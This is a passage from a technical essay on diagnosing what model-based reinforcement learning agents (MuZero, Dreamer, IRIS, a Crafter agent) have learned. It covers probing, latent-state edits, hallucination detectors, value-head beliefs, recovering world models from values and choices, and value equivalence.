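Guei and colleagues found this effect in Go, where averaging values over 15 or 30 steps of a rollout gave much smaller errors than taking a single value. The result was similar in Gomoku, where errors levelled off at around 0.2. Averaging made no difference in Pong, which suggests that the errors were all in the same direction. They measured error against the value head's output for real positions, so their results show how much the rollouts distorted the values, not whether the values were correct.

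Averaging can't remove errors that consistently favour one move over another. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors in the deeper rollouts had built up. So to attribute a bad move to a false prediction deep in the search tree, an engineer would also have to show that correcting the prediction changes the move.

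### Probing for particular facts

Probes avoid the problem of the missing ball by looking for one fact at a time. To train one, a researcher needs latent states for which they know the true answer, such as the ball's horizontal position. The usual score on new examples is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true answer, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average answer. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

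Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND starts from random noise and gradually turns it into the next frame. Zhang took 10,000 frames from each game, obtained the true positions from the console's memory, and fitted both linear probes and small neural networks to every layer. The best layers gave these scores for Breakout:

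| Source of the reading | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| IRIS, neural network | 0.91 | 0.59 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 0.91 | 0.63 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

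In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position with scores of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

The almost perfect probe results for the paddle and the game score are the least informative, since a probe on the raw pixels does just as well. The ball is better evidence because probes on raw pixels or on an untrained network can't locate it. Training must therefore have put the ball's position into a form that is easy to extract.

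Even so, these probes give more information about the present than about the future. Zhang found that a probe for the ball's horizontal position scores 0.83 on the part of IRIS that converts frames into tokens, and only slightly higher, 0.85, on the transformer, which makes the predictions. To find out where a model predicts the ball will go, a researcher has to apply the probe to latent states from a rollout.

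High probe scores don't guarantee good planning. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that, on a task called TwoRoom, its model's latent states scored as well as or better than a rival model's on every probe, but the rival planned better. The paper attributes the gap to something other than missing information in the latent states, such as the dynamics model or the planning procedure.

### When a probe finds nothing

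A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) separates three questions that a single score can hide. The first is whether a fact is reachable, meaning that something in the training data or targets could identify it. The second is whether it is admitted, meaning that a simple probe can recover it from the trained latent state above a chosen threshold. The third is which source the model relies on when several could have supplied the fact.

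The coin's position may be unreachable in this sense for an agent that only saw coins beside the wall, and more training on the same levels wouldn't help.

A world model's latent state can also lack facts that could be computed from its inputs. Vakalis built an artificial environment in which a hidden number controlled how one part of the input changed over time. No single frame revealed the number, but a simple calculation on successive frames recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.81. Probes could not find the number in a world model trained to predict its next input. Using it would have reduced the training loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added an output that had to predict the number, a probe could recover it from the latent state with a score of 0.78, although in a second training run this worked only when the new output was given ten times the weight.

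This matters for MuZero because its training targets cover little of the environment. In another of Vakalis's experiments, the environment had four hidden quantities. When a world model also learned to predict a single value that combined all four, a probe recovered them with an overall score of 0.10. When the model had to predict each quantity, the score rose to 0.77. A MuZero agent could likewise predict value well from a latent state that reveals little about the facts that determine that value.

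A model can use information that a probe can't find. In a different experiment, probes failed to recover a parameter from a model's record of past movements, but that record still slightly improved the model's predictions. Probe results also depend partly on chance. Vakalis trained 20 copies of one model with the same data and settings, and a probe found the parameter in nine of them. An engineer therefore can't assume that a probe result from one agent holds for another with identical training.

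### Changing a latent state

To find out whether a model uses a fact, researchers can change the fact inside the latent state and see what follows. A linear probe provides an obvious way to do this, because its weights define a direction $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ along which its answer increases. The researcher shifts the latent state $\mathbf{h}$ along it,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

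and compares the model's predictions before and after.

Zhang did this to a middle layer of IRIS. Larger shifts caused larger changes in the predicted tokens, with correlations of about 0.97 for both coordinates of the ball and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The same shift had about 16 times as much effect for the paddle as for the ball, which Zhang takes as a sign that IRIS relies more on the paddle's position.

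That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Pushing a network's internal state further in almost any direction is likely to change its output more, and Zhang didn't compare the probe directions with random ones. The experiment also measured only how much the predictions changed. If the shift moved the ball to the right inside the model, the next predicted frame should show the ball further to the right, but Zhang didn't test this. For the paddle, the same numerical shift might correspond to a larger movement on the screen.

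In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) trained a small version of Dreamer on simple control tasks and probed its memory for signs that its recent predictions had been wrong. On the task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, a running count of recent surprises explained 80% of the variation in the probe's output. Removing the probe's direction from the memory changed that output far more than removing any of 50 random directions.

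Some of that effect is automatic, since the experiment removed exactly what the probe measures. The edit didn't clearly change the error in Dreamer's next prediction in any of five training runs, which is a more useful result. The memory contained a readable record of recent mistakes, but predicting the next step didn't seem to depend on that record.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used a stricter test. They trained a recurrent network with a hidden state of 192 numbers to predict the motion of two colliding discs. They then compared hidden states between pairs of situations that differed only in one disc's velocity, and found four directions that captured enough of the difference. They edited the hidden state once along those directions and let the model run for 12 steps with no further input. The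 rollout followed the path that a disc with the new velocity would have taken, and the facts that should not have changed stayed the same.

This is much better evidence that a model uses a fact, because the edit produced the right consequences over time. The same method failed for position, where the edits didn't pass the tests for changing only that fact. Even for velocity, the effect spread quickly to the rest of the hidden state. An experimenter can insert a new velocity using the four directions, but the model may not store velocity there.

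Edits based on probes work less well in larger models. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct mistaken predictions in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, which is based on a transformer. They compared ten kinds of learned edit with a benchmark that copied in the internal values the model would have computed from the real observation. The benchmark shows how much improvement is possible, but it isn't a practical repair because it needs the right answer in advance. In CoinRun, the gains in each model's terrain prediction accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows.

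| World model | Probe-based edit: at once | Probe-based edit: next 8 steps | Benchmark: at once | Benchmark: next 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 3.05 | 2.25 | 7.62 | 4.14 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| STORM | 0.71 | 0.44 | 6.17 | 3.35 |

A direction that works well for reading a fact may work poorly for changing it. Across three tasks, the benchmark improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task and beat the best learned edit in eight. Many learned edits had effects too small to distinguish from zero. In 25 of the 90 combinations of edit, model and task, the edit helped on the examples used to tune it but did harm on new ones.

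Yao and colleagues also traced how corrections persisted. In DreamerV3, most of the later effect remained when they restored the original discrete variables $z_t$ one step after the edit, but it disappeared when they restored the running memory $h_t$. Engineers studying what shapes Dreamer's longer-range predictions should therefore examine the memory as well as the variables that encode the current frame.

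A cruder intervention, replacing the trained world model with a randomly initialised one, can show whether the agent needs the world model. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) describes a planner that had to close a door by following a series of target images. It succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts with a trained world model and in 27 with a randomly initialised one, because it only had to push the door in whatever way made the current view look more like the next target. When the researchers added snow to the images and used a newer encoder, the planner again succeeded 28 times with the trained model but never with the untrained one. Accurate readings of the world model could therefore help explain the agent's behaviour with the snowy images, but would be irrelevant to its behaviour with the clear ones.

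### Detecting unreliable predictions

An engineer would also want to know when a rollout can't be trusted. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model based on Dreamer 4 using 200 simulated control tasks. They sorted its plausible but false predictions into three kinds.

In perceptual hallucination, the error occurs before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the encoder and decoder might put the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from training. In action-marginalized hallucination, the prediction barely depends on the chosen action. Hansen and Wang tested for this by shuffling actions between examples, and counted the actions as ignored if the prediction error rose by less than 10%. In scene-diverging hallucination, a rollout reaches something physically impossible,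 such as a ball in Pong teleporting back into play. Hansen and Wang counted a rollout as divergent if it was no more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

Perceptual hallucination could mislead an engineer in the CoinRun example. If every training level had a coin beside the wall, the decoder might add a coin to any image of the wall. The engineer would see a coin at the end of the rollout and diagnose a false belief, even if the world model had correctly predicted a bare wall. The engineer could test for this by encoding and decoding a real image of a bare wall. If a coin appears, the fault lies in the encoder or the decoder, and the decoded rollout can't establish what the world model predicts.

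Hansen and Wang propose three detectors, none of which needs labelled examples or extra training:

- Decode a predicted latent state, encode the resulting image, and measure how far the new latent state is from the original.
- Measure how much the predicted frame changes during the final stages of removing noise from it.
- Generate the same prediction several times from different random noise and measure how much the results disagree.

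They divided each measurement by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast-moving scenes raise all three. Across 9,000 test sequences, each detector's correlation with rollout accuracy had an absolute value of about 0.8. They measured detection as the probability that a case with the problem would get a higher reading than a case without it, where guessing would give 0.5. They aggregated these results by task.

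| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding error | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Instability while removing noise | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Disagreement between predictions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Motion in the scene alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The detectors are clearly useful for finding ignored actions. For diverging rollouts, they barely outperform a measure of motion, and some of their success may come from dividing by that measure. Because Hansen and Wang aggregated by task, the table is better evidence of which tasks a model handles badly than of which individual rollouts to distrust.

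Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds of hallucination come mainly from gaps in the training data. Their detectors check for signs that the training data covers a situation poorly, such as disagreement between repeated predictions. But if every wall in the training data had a coin beside it, the model might consistently predict a coin beside a wall that has none. The predicted scene would also resemble the training data and change little when decoded and re-encoded, so all three detectors could report low uncertainty about the false prediction. The detectors also suit only some agents. MuZero has no decoder and its dynamics function is deterministic, so none of the three would work on it without changes.

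### Encoding the present and predicting the future

Suppose that a decoder and a set of probes all work well on the current latent state. The model might still be wrong about what happens next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a faithful world model by two conditions. If $z_t$ is the latent state that the agent encodes from its observations up to time $t$, $s_t$ is the true state of the environment and $\hat{f}$ is the world model, then

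$$\hat{f}(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_t = z'_{t'} \;\Rightarrow\; s_t = s'_{t'}$$

where the primes mark a second trajectory. The first condition requires the predicted latent state to match the one that the agent would encode after actually taking the action. The second requires different situations to have different latent states.

Each condition can hold without the other. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that if an encoder gives two different outcomes the same latent state, a world model can predict that state with no error. A CoinRun agent whose latent state omits the coin could therefore satisfy the first condition perfectly.

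Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed the opposite case with the cart and pole. They gave a planner the exact physical state and the true simulator, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly because the noise didn't affect it, but the planner's reward fell as the predictions got worse.

They then tested trained agents by comparing the latent states predicted in a rollout with those encoded from what actually happened. A score of 100% means the two match exactly. After ten steps of the cart-and-pole task, DreamerV3 scored 95% with exact physical measurements as input and 64% with images. TD-MPC2, an agent that learns to predict latent states, rewards and values without reconstructing observations, scored 97% with measurements and 30% with images. These tests used random actions, so they may understate accuracy on the routes the agents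 usually take.

Velocity was one source of the problem. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, and probes recovered velocities less accurately than positions. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities at the start of the rollout raised its ten-step score from 30% to 81%. The same change didn't help DreamerV3.

Agents with inaccurate rollouts could still earn high rewards. To find out how, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy heads and planned with its frozen world model alone. This worked as well as the complete agent when rollouts were accurate, but performance dropped sharply when the agent had learned from images to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. They conclude that the heads had been compensating for errors in the world model. If so, the agent's knowledge of how the pole moves is partly in those heads, and an engineer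 who reads only the world model will underestimate what the agent has learned.

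## Beliefs stored in the value head

If an agent's heads can compensate for errors in its world model, then the heads contain some of what the agent has learned about its environment. KataGo's value head, for example, stored a belief about which player would win. To find other such beliefs, an engineer has to read the value head as well as the world model, but the value head outputs only a single number.

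### Changing one feature at a time

To find out which facts affect that number, an engineer can change one feature of a state, leave everything else alone, and record how much the predicted value changes:

$$\Delta V = V(s_{\text{changed}}) - V(s)$$

If removing a key from the scene lowers the predicted value when a locked door is nearby but doesn't change it otherwise, the value head's output depends on a connection between keys and doors. This method requires only a way to edit what the agent observes, without a probe or any knowledge of how the latent state is organised.

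In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used the method on an agent that has no explicit world model. They trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization, a common algorithm that learns a policy head and a value head. The agent played Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on *Minecraft*, in which it gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. The game has 22 achievements, and each earns a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes it in an episode. The reward also rises by 0.1 for each point of health gained and falls by 0.1 for each point lost. The agent sees only its surroundings and has no memory of earlier steps.

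After 10 billion steps of training, Naderi and her co-authors froze the network and recorded 10,000 episodes. They then ran an "expected-ordering test". For each chosen state, they made several edited versions, used the rules of the game to decide which should have the highest value, and counted how often the value head ranked that version highest. To test whether it had learned that mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe, they chose states just before the agent mined its first diamond. They made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The version with both should have the highest value.

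| Expected ordering | States tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe beats the other three combinations | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe beats the other three combinations | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Ripe plant beats unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Nearby water adds most value when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| A nearby cow adds most value when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.24% |

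Random guessing would score 25% on the first two tests and 50% on the third. Every achievement earns a reward of 1, so the first three results can't come from the agent preferring diamonds to iron or plants. They are evidence of what the agent believes it can obtain.

The diamond test is weaker than it looks, though. Suppose a value head simply adds 0.5 for a visible diamond and 0.1 for an iron pickaxe, with no connection between the two. The version with both gets 0.6, the highest of the four, so this value head would pass every time. A stricter test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe:

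$$\big[V(\text{diamond, pickaxe}) - V(\text{pickaxe})\big] - \big[V(\text{diamond}) - V(\text{neither})\big] > 0$$

The simple value head scores exactly zero on this. A separate finding that extra items in the inventory usually lower the predicted value supports the original result. If the pickaxe subtracts 0.1 instead of adding it, the simple value head gives 0.4 to the version with both items and 0.5 to the version with only the diamond, so it fails. The high success rate therefore probably reflects a learned connection between the diamond and the pickaxe.

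The evidence has other limits. All of it comes from one trained agent. The first three tests used states from just before a success, so they don't show whether the value head can recognise a diamond that the agent could reach only after a long detour. To remove a diamond, the researchers replaced it with stone, which the agent can also mine.

### A full inventory and a lake of lava

Predicted value was high at the start of an episode and fell towards zero as the agent collected achievements. Since the agent has no memory, Naderi and colleagues suspected that the value head was using the inventory to estimate how much reward was left. They took one observation a fifth of the way through each episode and another four fifths of the way through, then swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of the 10,000 pairs, the later inventory lowered the predicted value in both scenes.

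This is a sensible inference, because an agent with a full set of tools has usually collected most of the rewards. But it can hide other knowledge. When there is stone nearby, the predicted value is typically lower if the agent has a wood pickaxe than if it doesn't, even though it needs the pickaxe to mine the stone. By this stage of training the agent was collecting stone in practically every episode, so it had evidently learned what the pickaxe was for, despite the ordering of the values. A failed ordering is therefore weak evidence that a belief is missing.

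The agent also had a strange habit. In 69.0% of the recorded episodes, it died by walking into lava. Starvation costs the agent 0.1 for every point of health it loses, whereas lava ends the episode at once and costs nothing. Even a temporary loss of health is slightly bad. With the agent's discount of 0.99, losing a point and regaining it ten steps later is worth

$$-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx -0.01$$

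Just before the agent entered the lava, its food, water or energy had fallen to two or below in 99.2% of cases, and the predicted value was negative in about 72%. The researchers then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying. It stopped walking into lava and did better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant.

Value depends on the policy, so a prediction near or below zero can be accurate for an agent that rarely finds diamonds and often walks into lava, even though a better policy would earn more. The negative values therefore need not mean that the agent believed the world had nothing left to offer. Of the episodes in which it never found a diamond, 64.2% ended in lava while a reward of 1 was still available. The agent had not learned the wrong goal either, since dying in lava really did lose less reward than starving. It had correctly learned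 a badly designed reward, a case that the engineer's table for CoinRun does not include.

### Rules of the game or regularities in the return

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model. But the world models in MuZero and Dreamer predict next states, and none of the Crafter tests involves a next state. A table could pass the diamond test by listing the average return that followed each of the four combinations of diamond and pickaxe, with no information about what the scene looks like after the agent swings the pickaxe. The success rate on each test rose during training as the agent began to complete the relevant achievement, which we'd expect if the value head were learning such averages.

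The safer conclusion is that the value head has learned regularities in the return that match some rules of the game. This matters for diagnosis because a wrong regularity would mislead the agent just as a wrong prediction would. It doesn't show that anyone could use the value head to generate a rollout, although under some conditions values do contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's dynamics.

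### From action values to a world model

An action value $Q_g(s,a)$ is the return that an agent expects for goal $g$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. If the reward $r_g$ depends on the state the agent enters, action values obey the equation

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big]$$

Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of the transitions $P$ to find the action values $Q$. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. It takes the agent's $Q$, policy, reward and discount as given and solves the Bellman equation for $P$, the only unknown.

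Take a lamp that is either dark or lit. The agent can press a button or wait, and waiting changes nothing. Pressing the button in the dark lights the lamp with an unknown probability $p$. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the lamp lit, and the discount is 0.9. Suppose its policy is always to wait. A press that works is then worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, and a press that fails is worth 0, so

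$$Q(\text{dark, press}) = 10p + 0(1-p)$$

If the agent's action value for pressing is 7, its implicit belief is that the button works 70% of the time.

Now suppose the lamp can light up blue or green, and both colours earn the same reward. An action value of 7 still implies a 70% chance of light, but it doesn't determine the chance of each colour. The action value for a second goal that rewards only blue would determine it. If that value is 4, the chances are 40% for blue, 30% for green and 30% for darkness. Letcher and her co-authors give a similar example of a maze with a single goal, where action values can show that a move brings the agent closer to the goal but can't distinguish between two squares equally far from it.

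Their theorems state how many goals are enough. For environments with a finite number of states that the agent fully observes, and with exact action values, the results are as follows:

- If each action always has the same result, one goal is enough for almost every choice of rewards. It fails when two states have the same value, counting the reward for entering them.
- If results are random, as many goals as there are states are enough, again for almost every choice of rewards.
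- If each action can lead only to a known set of $N$ states, $N-1$ goals are enough. The two-state lamp has two possible results and needed one goal, and the coloured lamp has three and needed two.

Extra discount factors or policies are not a general substitute for extra goals. When the action values are approximate, the error in the recovered transitions is at most a constant multiple of the error in the values, though that constant can be large.

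Earlier work used narrower versions of the idea. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) recovered the next state from a single value function when actions have predictable results and no two states share a value. *World Value Functions* (2022) inferred moves in a grid of rooms from values for many goals. Some inferred moves led to the wrong square because the values were not close enough to optimal, but the method recovered the dynamics when candidates were limited to neighbouring squares.

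Letcher and colleagues start with a candidate world model and adjust it until it agrees with the agent's action values as closely as possible. They trained agents to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to four positions, and then tested the method on them. The action values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered world model had an error of only 0.00012. The model can be accurate even when the values are not, because training pushes the values to be consistent with each other across real transitions, and the recovery method relies on that consistency more than on the values being the right size. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were close to optimal at reaching a particular joint velocity, a task the agent had never practised.

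They also trained two agents to drive a car up a hill, one with goals for position and the other with goals for velocity. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Agents with different goals may therefore share mistakes as well as accurate beliefs, although some of the shared error could come from the recovery method.

None of this applies directly to the agents discussed so far. The Crafter agent sees only part of its world, a case the theorems don't cover. MuZero, Dreamer and the Crafter agent all have value heads that score states rather than actions, and usually for one task. If the lamp agent always waits, the value of a dark lamp is 0 however well the button works, so the value head contains no information about the button. MuZero's tree search computes action values, but it uses the world model to compute them, so working backwards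 from them would mostly recover the model the engineer already had.

### From choices to a world model

An agent's choices can also reveal what it has learned about the dynamics. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that choose actions based on a goal given as input. The method presents the agent with choices that amount to bets on what will happen.

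Suppose that pressing the button also switches off a lit lamp, so that the agent can repeat the experiment. The engineer gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. It can press the button first, and then at most $k$ of ten further presses made while the lamp is off must light it. Or it can wait first, and then more than $k$ of those ten presses must light it. The agent's first action shows which result it considers more likely. If the button works 70% of the time, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. As the engineer raises $k$ from zero, an optimal agent will therefore wait first for each $k$ up to six and press first from seven onward. The engineer can infer from the switch at seven out of ten that the button's probability of working is near 0.7.

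The theorem requires a finite environment that the agent fully observes, with fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions, and a way to get from every state to every other. The agent must follow a deterministic policy. For every goal made up of at most $n$ steps, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. The estimate $\hat{P}$ then satisfies

$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

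Ten presses correspond to $n = 21$. For a perfect agent and a true probability of 0.7, the error is then at most 0.145. With a hundred presses, it is at most 0.046. If the agent is only half as likely to succeed as the best possible one, the error with ten presses is at most 0.205.

For $n = 1$ the formula gives no bound, and a second theorem shows that no other method could do better if the agent pursues only immediate goals. Suppose the goal is for the lamp to be lit at the next step, and the agent presses. This shows that pressing is at least as likely to work as waiting. But both actions could have the same probability of working, anywhere from 0 to 1, and pressing would still be optimal.

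Action values contain more information than choices here. With a discount of 0, only the next step counts and the action value for pressing is $p$, so an engineer could read the probability directly from the agent. The agent's choices would show only which action it rated higher.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. With the longest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence condition. These agents planned with learned world models, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a world model from an agent known to have one.

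The competence condition is the main difficulty for diagnosis. An engineer usually investigates an agent because it has failed, and a failed agent may not be competent enough for the theorem to apply. Richens and his co-authors offer a way round this, which is to assume instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this assumes that the agent has such a model and acts on it, which is part of what the engineer wants to find out. The original theorem proves only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

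### When the two models disagree

An agent with an explicit world model may therefore hold a second set of beliefs about its environment in its value head. If the agent has action values for enough goals, these beliefs can amount to a complete world model. In an agent like MuZero or Dreamer, they will usually be more fragmentary. In either case, they can conflict with the explicit world model.

Suppose the lamp agent now presses the button whenever the lamp is dark and waits whenever it is lit. The value of a dark lamp is then

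$$V(\text{dark}) = \frac{10p}{0.1 + 0.9p}$$

which is 9.59 if the button works 70% of the time. The button wears out and now works only 20% of the time, so the correct value is 7.14. The world model learns the new probability, but the value head continues to output 9.59. An engineer who checks the world model finds that the agent has the facts right, and the reward head still correctly predicts 1 for a lit lamp. If the agent goes on pressing the worn button when there is a better lamp in the next room, both checks leave its behaviour unexplained. The outdated belief is in the value head.

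MuZero's reward head can learn a new reward while its value head still reflects the old one. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) points out that when the reward changes in one region and the agent's new experience is confined to that region, MuZero's value targets for states outside it stay the same.

Disagreement can also arise when nothing has changed. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that when outcomes are random, MuZero's loss may not produce the correct value function even if the world model is perfect. For the earlier agent that presses once and then always waits, a perfect model might sample a lit lamp when the real lamp stayed dark. Training would then pull the value of a lit lamp towards the return that followed a dark one. If the button works 70% of the time, this part of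 the loss pulls the values of both states towards 7, when they should be 10 for lit and 0 for dark. *λ-models* (2023) adds that when the world model and value function train together in such an environment, neither settles on the correct solution.

An engineer can look for disagreement by comparing the value head's output with what a rollout implies:

$$D_h(s) = V(s) - \Big[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat{r}_k + \gamma^h V(\hat{s}_h)\Big]$$

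Here $\hat{r}_k$ and $\hat{s}_h$ are the rewards and final state the model predicts over $h$ steps, averaged over many rollouts if results are random. The rollouts must follow the policy whose return the value head predicts, or the comparison will show a gap even when the model and value head are both correct. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) uses a related measure, comparing the rewards MuZero predicts for a series of actions with those the real environment gives.

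For the worn button, a single predicted step gives $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 9.59 \approx 8.90$. The gap is only 0.69, although the value head is wrong by 2.45, because most of the one-step estimate comes from the value head. Longer rollouts reveal more of the disagreement, but they also rely more on the world model, and Guei and colleagues found that its errors tend to grow over a rollout. A large gap shows that the two parts disagree, but not which of them is wrong. To find out, the engineer would have to press the real button and count how often the lamp lights.

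## What training fixes about the model and what it leaves open

Comparing the value head with a rollout can show that two parts of an agent disagree, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right. Training mostly scores the parts on results they produce together, such as a predicted return. When different combinations of parts can produce the same result, as many can, the training objective doesn't determine what any single part contains. This weakens the argument's third premise, that an observer can interpret each part without examining the other.

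### Two models with one answer

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to open a door. Beyond it are a treasure room, where the agent can expect future rewards worth 10, and an empty room worth 0. The discount is 0.9. One version of the agent predicts that opening the door earns nothing and always leads to the treasure room. Another predicts an immediate reward of 4.5 and an even chance of each room. Both give the same value for opening the door:

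$$\text{certain arrival: } 0 + 0.9\times 10 = 9 \qquad \text{even chance: } 4.5 + 0.9\,(0.5\times 10 + 0.5\times 0) = 9$$

There are infinitely many other possibilities. For any probability $p$ of reaching the treasure room, a predicted reward of $9(1-p)$ also gives 9.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call models like these value equivalent. By "model" they mean the transition probabilities and the rewards together. Two models, $(r, p)$ and $(\tilde r, \tilde p)$, are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

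$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big] = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

for every state $s$, every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every value function $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. The value functions don't have to be correct. Any way of assigning numbers to states will do. The example has one policy, which is to open the door, and one value function, which assigns 10 and 0 to the rooms.

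If thieves empty the treasure room, its worth drops to 0. The model with certain arrival then gives 0 for opening the door, while the model with an even chance gives 4.5. Requiring agreement on this value function as well removes the ambiguity, because both rooms are now worth nothing and the answer is just the predicted reward. Once we know the reward, we can work out the probability from the original answer of 9.

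Suppose the door actually gives no reward and always leads to the treasure room. In the agent that predicts an even chance of reaching that room, an engineer would find a false belief in the world model and an error of 4.5 in the reward head. While the treasure room is worth 10, these errors cancel, so they don't cause a bad decision about the door. After the theft, the agent still values the door at 4.5 and would choose it over a certain reward of 3. The reward head causes all of this error, because the false belief about which room comes next no longer affects the door's value. An engineer can read each error separately, but has to check the other part and the value function to know whether the error matters.

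### Adding policies and value functions

The more policies and value functions two models must agree on, the fewer models qualify. Grimm and colleagues prove that with enough of both, only the true model remains, provided that the agent is able to represent it. They also calculate how quickly the possibilities shrink when the reward is already known. In an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, agreement on $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions leaves at most

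$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

numbers in the transition model undetermined. For a column of five squares with two actions, the transition model has 40 free numbers to begin with. If the policies cover both actions in every square, at most 30 remain free after two value functions, at most 10 after four and none after five. With only one policy, the limit never falls below 25, because a single policy can't reveal what each action does separately.

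Independence matters here. Once the reward is known, a value function that doubles every number in an earlier one adds no information.

Grimm and colleagues see the remaining freedom as an advantage. A small network can't model everything, so they propose training it to model only what planning needs. In their experiments, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models of the same limited capacity trained to predict transitions. Designers therefore have a practical reason to prefer an objective that makes the world model harder to interpret.

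### The same ambiguity in decision theory

A similar problem arises when philosophers try to infer a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey assigned each proposition a desirability, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If two propositions can't both be true, the desirability of "one or the other" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by probability.

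Take a football supporter with these attitudes to a match, and compare an alternative set:

| Result | Probability | Desirability | Alternative probability | Alternative desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Draw | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Both sets rank every combination of results in the same order, so we can't tell from a supporter's preferences which set describes them. For example, "a win or a draw" has a desirability of 0.33 in the original and 0.29 in the alternative, which puts it between a win and a draw in each. The original supporter thinks a win and a loss are equally likely, and would mind losing as much as they would enjoy winning. The alternative supporter thinks a win is three times as likely as a loss, and would mind losing three times as much as they would enjoy winning.

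If we set the desirability of a certainty at 0, any constant $c$ that keeps $1 + c\,d$ positive for every desirability $d$ gives another pair that fits:

$$P' = P\,(1 + c\,d) \qquad d' = \frac{d}{1 + c\,d}$$

The table uses $c = 0.5$. Probability times desirability stays the same for each result, much as the prize's expected value stayed the same when its worth rose and the chance of getting it fell. The ambiguity disappears if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because only $c = 0$ then keeps the probabilities positive.

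The parallel with Jeffrey's theory is closest when an engineer can see only an agent's choices or values. An engineer who can inspect the agent's internals has more evidence, because the reward head and the world model output separate numbers. Training also uses the reward the environment actually gave, a kind of evidence that Jeffrey's theory lacks.

### What observed rewards settle

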